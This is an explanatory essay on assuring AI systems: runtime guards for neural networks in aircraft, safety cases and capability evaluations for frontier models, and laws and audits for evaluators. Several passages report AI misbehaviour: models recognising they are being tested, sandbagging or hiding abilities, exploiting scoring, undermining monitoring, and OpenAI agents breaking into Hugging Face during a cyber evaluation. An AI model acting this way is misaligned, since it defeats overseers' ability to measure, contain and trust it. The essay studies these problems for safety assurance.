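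A flight controller works continuously, so engineers measure A's failure rate per hour. Burns and Littlewood derive a similar product for control systems that have to meet deadlines in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. If the network would leave the safe region once in 10,000 hours without a guard, and the guard has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, plus failures from shared causes. That chance, p_B, has to cover the monitor, the switch and the backup controller. With the same guard, meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures would require a network that leaves the safe region at most once in a million hours.

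Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the proof about the guard, as long as the proof allows for any command the new network can give. ASTM therefore expects developers to be able to upgrade the unassured component with few changes to the aircraft's approval. But retraining may change p_A, so developers who rely on the product have to test the new version. With no evidence about the network, p_A could be as high as 1, and the bound would be only 10⁻³.

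### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards mainly because they have little confidence in black-box tests of learned components. A guard can improve both the system's safety and the confidence assessors can have in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a safe operating region, or "viability domain", in easily measured quantities. Operators of a nuclear plant can protect the reactor core by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything inside it. None of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they examined mentioned such protection. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

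This argument is convincing when engineers can identify the right region, but identifying it is part of validating the requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to that step. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because fuel had stopped flowing to their tanks, although other tanks held plenty. The computer controlling the pumps could not send commands because of a fault. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

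### A test on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used for autonomy research. The guard used control barrier functions, which measure how far the aircraft is inside its safe region and limit how quickly it can approach the edge. For example, a rule might let an aircraft approach a limit at 10 feet per second when it is 50 feet away, but at only 2 feet per second when it is 10 feet away. The guard gradually blended a backup controller's commands with the pilot's instead of switching abruptly to the backup.

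In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, the guard passed all 14 test points, which covered various combinations of limits and included some where pilots deliberately tried to break those limits. This is good evidence that such a guard can work on a fast aircraft with real sensors and delays, but 14 tests are too few to show that it rarely fails. Even if they were independent and representative, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about 19 per cent of the time.

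The commands came from human pilots, not a neural network. A pilot trying to break a limit may be a harder test than a network meant to fly normally, but a network could also produce rapid changes that no pilot could make.

### Sensing danger without the network

The altitude guard can use altimeters, so it doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. The runway-finding network is harder to guard because it is meant to supply information that other sensors may lack. Engineers could compare its answer with satellite navigation and a database of runway positions. If the satellite position is accurate to within 15 metres, the guard can reject an answer that is 100 metres to one side, but not one that is 10 metres off, even though a 10-metre error could put a wheel off the runway.

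A second neural network could look for the runway more precisely, but it might also mistake banks of ploughed snow for the runway's edges. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, partly because it could make their behaviour impossible to verify. The National Academies committee warns that extra safeguards may not fully compensate for a learned component's recognition errors, and that a system may not detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for.

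Errors in conventional sensors can also make the guard fail. If faulty altitude data causes both the network and the guard to fail once in a million hours, it adds 10⁻⁶ per hour to the failure rate, ten times the product of the other two figures. The input manager can reduce this risk by comparing several sensors, which MCAS could not do because it relied on only one.

### A safe fallback

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that wherever the learned component operates, the system needs a monitor that can detect the component's misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the engineers have to add it or forbid operation there. A reactor's backup can shut it down, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs a backup that can fly it.

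Sometimes the fallback can be crude. In a German Aerospace Center project on cargo drones, the guard ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it doesn't fly over populated places. Ending the flight wouldn't be acceptable with passengers on board. An airliner whose runway network fails can usually abandon the landing and climb away, but this is a poor fallback if it has too little fuel for another approach.

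People can also be part of the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot with a conventional backup and a pilot who can disconnect both. But if the pilot takes five seconds to react while the aircraft climbs at 20 feet per second, the aircraft uses up the whole 100-foot margin before the pilot acts.

### Needless takeovers

On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the pilots lost their main displays while trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked exactly as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor indicator of faulty data.

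When a needless takeover could be this dangerous, they suggest that the probability of a fault that could cause one may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶. A higher probability is acceptable if the consequences are mild or testing has shown that needless takeovers are rare.

Even harmless takeovers are a nuisance if they happen often. If the altitude guard took over needlessly once in 1,000 flight hours, a fleet flying 3 million hours a year would have 3,000 needless takeovers a year. Triggering at 50 feet instead of 65 would give the backup more room, but ordinary gusts would trigger it more often. The learned controller would then spend less time in control, and the airline would benefit less from it.

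### Tasks without a simple safe region

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards when a result is hard to produce but easier to check. Advice and research often don't fit this description. Suppose a chatbot recommends doses of medicine. A guard could reject any dose above the published maximum, but a smaller dose might still kill a patient with kidney disease, which the patient may not have mentioned. Checking the advice properly would take much of the knowledge needed to give it.

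A company could use another AI model as the guard, such as one that reads the chatbot's reasoning, but it would then have to assure that model too. The system may also lack a safe fallback. Refusing to answer is usually safe when somebody asks about vitamins, but not when somebody with chest pain asks whether to call an ambulance.

Guards can still limit what an AI system does with its conclusions. If a research agent controls a laboratory heater, a fixed cut-off can keep the temperature below 80°C whatever the agent commands. The cut-off can prevent a fire, but it doesn't check whether the drug the agent recommends after the experiment is safe to take.

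## What evidence is accepted for general-purpose AI models?

A fixed cut-off can protect a laboratory because somebody knows what the heater is for and how hot it may safely get. People know less about a general-purpose model that controls the heater, because the same model may also be drafting emails, screening job applicants and writing software for other users. Its developer therefore can't describe its environment, list the hazards of every use or specify a correct answer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect that many people will typically use such a model in open-ended ways.

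The danger also depends on how a model is used. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may need independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. The paper proposes that each finding apply to only one version of a model in one use, much as the FAA certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane.

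Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) can't wait until they know every use, so they mostly limit themselves to asking whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. This makes the problem manageable, but it leaves the companies that use the model to deal with errors such as a wrong dose of medicine or a faulty altitude-hold program. According to Kalkar and colleagues, those companies rarely have the information they need from the developer.

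### What developers publish

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what they found. System cards combine several kinds of evidence that support different claims.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when evaluators push it to do its best. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases safeguard requirements on the results. A model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Unlike most safety tests, which a system passes by doing something well, tests for dangerous abilities are reassuring when the model does badly. But a model can do badly for many reasons besides lacking the ability.

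Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it respects a warning or cheats on a task it can't complete. AI-run audits with tools such as Petri test for the same tendencies. Both kinds of evidence are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did in many of Anthropic's 2026 audits.

Outside reviewers can repeat or check any of this work. Kalkar and colleagues report that this mostly happens when the developer invites or pays the reviewer, which leaves the developer in control of the terms. Some developers have reportedly limited what reviewers could see or given them very little time.

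A list of results, however long, doesn't explain why they are enough to justify releasing the model. A safety case has to.

### Building a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, supporting evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue that it is safe.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model online to anyone with a free account, and worries that an amateur might use it to attack a power company's computers. The developer claims that the model wouldn't help any amateur carry out an attack they couldn't have managed without it. Four smaller claims could support this one.

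| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The evaluators have considered every way an amateur could use the model for such an attack | Reports from security experts | An amateur may find a way that the experts missed |
| 2. For each of these ways, an amateur who could get the model to help with a real attack could also get it to pass at least one test | Analysis of the skills that each kind of attack needs | The model may help without any of the tested skills |
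| 3. The evaluators got the model to perform as well as any amateur could | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Somebody may find a better method next month |
| 4. The model failed every test | Test results | The grader may have missed a success |

If all four are true, the main claim follows. An amateur who could use the model for an attack could also get it to pass a test, and the evaluators would have done so too. But the model failed every test.

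*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the first three claims as assumptions that developers usually leave unstated. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and they want outside experts to review the defence.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends arguments in which the smaller claims logically guarantee the larger one, because then "doubts have nowhere to hide". It calls a reason for doubt a defeater. A defeater may show that the evidence is too weak, for example because the evaluators tested an earlier version of the model, or that the claim is false, as a successful attack by an amateur would. The developer has to answer each defeater, change the system, or record the remaining doubt and openly accept it. The paper also suggests writing a countercase,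 which here would be the strongest argument that the model does have the ability.

The case also needs an expiry date. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software, plus some further training. Once the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

### The weak step

The claim that a model lacks an ability is hard to defend with test results. A passed test proves that the model has the ability, but a failed test shows only that these evaluators didn't get the model to use it with the methods they tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

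In a cybersecurity test called CyberSecEval 2, for example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. When researchers on another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

A measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe shows how much this matters. If c is the claim and e is the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

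(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

It is 1 when the evidence could appear only if the claim were true, and 0 when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Here, the claim c is that the model lacks the ability, and the evidence e is that it fails every test. Suppose that a model without the ability always fails, and that before testing, the evaluators put the chance that this model had the ability at 10 per cent.

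| Chance that evaluators would miss the ability | Weight of a clean result | Chance that the model has the ability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 9.1% |

The numbers here are only illustrative, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high". But if the evaluators don't know the right method, running more tests of the same kind won't move them from the bottom row to the top.

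The safety objective can make this much harder. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a model with the dangerous ability would cause such an event once in 1,000 years on average, the developer has to show that the probability of the model having that ability is below 1 in 10,000. If that probability is 10 per cent before testing, evaluators can miss the ability in no more than about 1 in 1,100 models that have it. Nobody has shown that evaluators are close to that reliable.

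Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators might be able to rule out misuse if they can draw out a model's abilities better than any attacker. Evaluators might have this advantage if they can use a version of the model without safety training or are allowed to fine-tune it. The argument is more believable for amateur attackers than for a government's hackers, and it fails if somebody steals the weights.

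Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem much worse for a model that might act on its own, because it could use abilities that no evaluator has discovered or deliberately do badly on the tests. The sandbagging experiment showed that fine-tuning can restore abilities a model is hiding, but this requires examples of correct answers, and evaluators have none for a kind of attack that nobody has invented. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can rely on lesser abilities to warn them of dangerous ones, because the two may appear together.

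Barnett and Thiergart are right that testing can't prove an upper limit on a model's capabilities, but they go too far in saying that a model's failure on a test gives no strong evidence on its own. If a model still can't write a working ten-line program after extensive fine-tuning, evaluators have good reason to think it can't run a cyberattack. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is much stronger for models close to the threshold of dangerous capability, where developers most need an answer.

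In cybersecurity, the best models have already reached that point. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model may have critical cyber abilities, so it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues expected this. They write that developers of such models would have to argue that their safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and concede that nobody yet knows how to assure this reliably. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model of this kind, assuming the developer also can't rule out that the model could hide its abilities or undermine monitoring.

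### Who sets the acceptable risk

The figure of 10⁻⁷ per year is only an illustration, and no public body has adopted it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to society. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. He thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave elected institutions to decide whether to accept it.

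Khlaaf and West accuse the AI industry of "safety revisionism", or using terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the rigorous methods they originally referred to. They argue that the industry uses fear of an AI race with China to justify lower standards, especially for military systems, and that lower standards would make the United States less secure. They also object that developers rarely specify what a model is for, because evaluators can't estimate risk from a test result without knowing how the model will be used.

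Starr distinguished the risk of one event that kills many people from each individual's risk of dying in a year. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and a design target of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ (Khlaaf and West quote the target in two forms that differ by a factor of ten). A developer whose safety objective counts only events with at least 1,000 deaths ignores the individual risk. A model whose bad medical advice killed 900 people a year, one at a time, could meet that objective.

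A company that sets its own threshold can also choose a convenient one. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 20 in the number of deaths, and there has been no public process for choosing between them.

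Khlaaf and West's claims about the industry's motives are hard to test, but their criticism of the thresholds doesn't depend on those claims. They also reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This seems too strict for driverless taxis, which replace human drivers, but it is reasonable for a military system that makes mistakes no person would make.

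### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support the idea of safety cases but find that AI researchers have adopted the term without most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about cases that a developer prepares when a finished model is ready for release. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not "because when planes are tested they do not crash".

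They also criticise particular arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. In the power company example, this would mean skipping claims 1 to 3 and going straight from "the model failed every test" to "the model is safe".

Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other safety-critical industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that the experience of those industries is no reason to trust AI developers' safety cases if the developers don't adopt the same methods. This is a good reply, but that experience is also weaker support than it sounds. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and they mention critics who think safety cases create false confidence, though practitioners mostly consider them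 effective.

OpenAI has since moved partway towards the engineers' position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

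According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI suggests, among other practices, that developers check training data for tasks that reward cheating, keep records that nobody can alter afterwards, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how people use the finished model.

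By November, the company had extended the idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews are closer to a case that follows the system through its life, and holding back a model suggests they can affect the company's decisions. But the reviewers it names are OpenAI's own committee and a committee of its foundation's board, while the traditional process requires more independence as the possible harm increases.

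### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a frontier model can cause real harm, unlike testing an altitude-hold program in a simulator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI concluded that isolating the test environment isn't enough on its own to contain its most capable models. Kalkar and colleagues mention other recent breaches by AI agents, including some that reached government data.

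Poor isolation can also spoil the results. If agents in separate runs can exchange messages, an evaluator can't treat the runs as independent tests. If agents can find out how the scoring works, their scores may measure how well they exploit it instead of the ability the test was meant to measure. A safety case should therefore include "the model could not reach anything outside the test" as a separate claim with its own evidence. The developer also needs a safety case for running the test itself.

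Help Net Security reports that after the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code, then assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Automated monitors now examine the models' activity and pass possible problems to AI investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are supposed to stop the work. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

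OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. An escape would reveal a weakness that engineers could fix. If no model escapes, OpenAI has learned only that these models didn't find a way out, which is weak evidence that none exists.

Better isolation also weakens the evidence. A programming agent in real use can look things up online and download software. Removing this access makes the test safer but less realistic, and the model may more easily detect that it is being tested. Evaluators can copy parts of the internet into the test environment, but then they have to show that the copy is realistic enough.

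### What laws and pledges require

American states began to legislate on outside evaluation in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their own pledges. Kalkar and colleagues describe both.

| Measure | What it requires or promises | What it sets for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 | Competence, and financial independence from the developers |
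| California SB 813 | The state will designate independent verification organisations, but nobody has to hire one | Expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Registration |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Independent evaluators will work inside the companies and see models before release | "Employee-like" access |
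| Connecticut HB 5222 | In a voluntary pilot programme, the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems | Expert leadership, and risk standards that the state sets |

Kalkar and colleagues report that only the pledges describe the access evaluators will get, and that none of the laws sets a failure rate or confidence level that a model must meet. The laws mostly regulate who the evaluators are. Many of the bills acknowledge that standards for judging AI systems don't yet exist and refer to existing guidance. An Illinois auditor may therefore have to decide what counts as enough evidence, or accept the developer's own standard.

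The pledges are also less secure than the laws, because companies can withdraw them. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already arisen, and that limits on time and information may weaken the evaluations. They propose that evaluators decide what access they need, that a public or independent body check whether the request is proportionate, and that disputes go to an arbitrator. Evaluators should also be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company can't gain by withholding information.

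In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would at least show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now.

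These levels measure confidence in the audit, whereas the integrity levels in industrial standards depend on the harm a failure could cause. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had followed its safety policy, even if that policy allowed too much risk. For a catastrophic risk, a regulator would need to set both the confidence required and the risk allowed.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a stricter proposal before Congress, would require licensed organisations to assess very large developers every six months. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) also calls for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. But models change much faster than yearly or six-monthly audits could follow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state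 the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when those conditions change, and that new reviews follow major releases and serious incidents.
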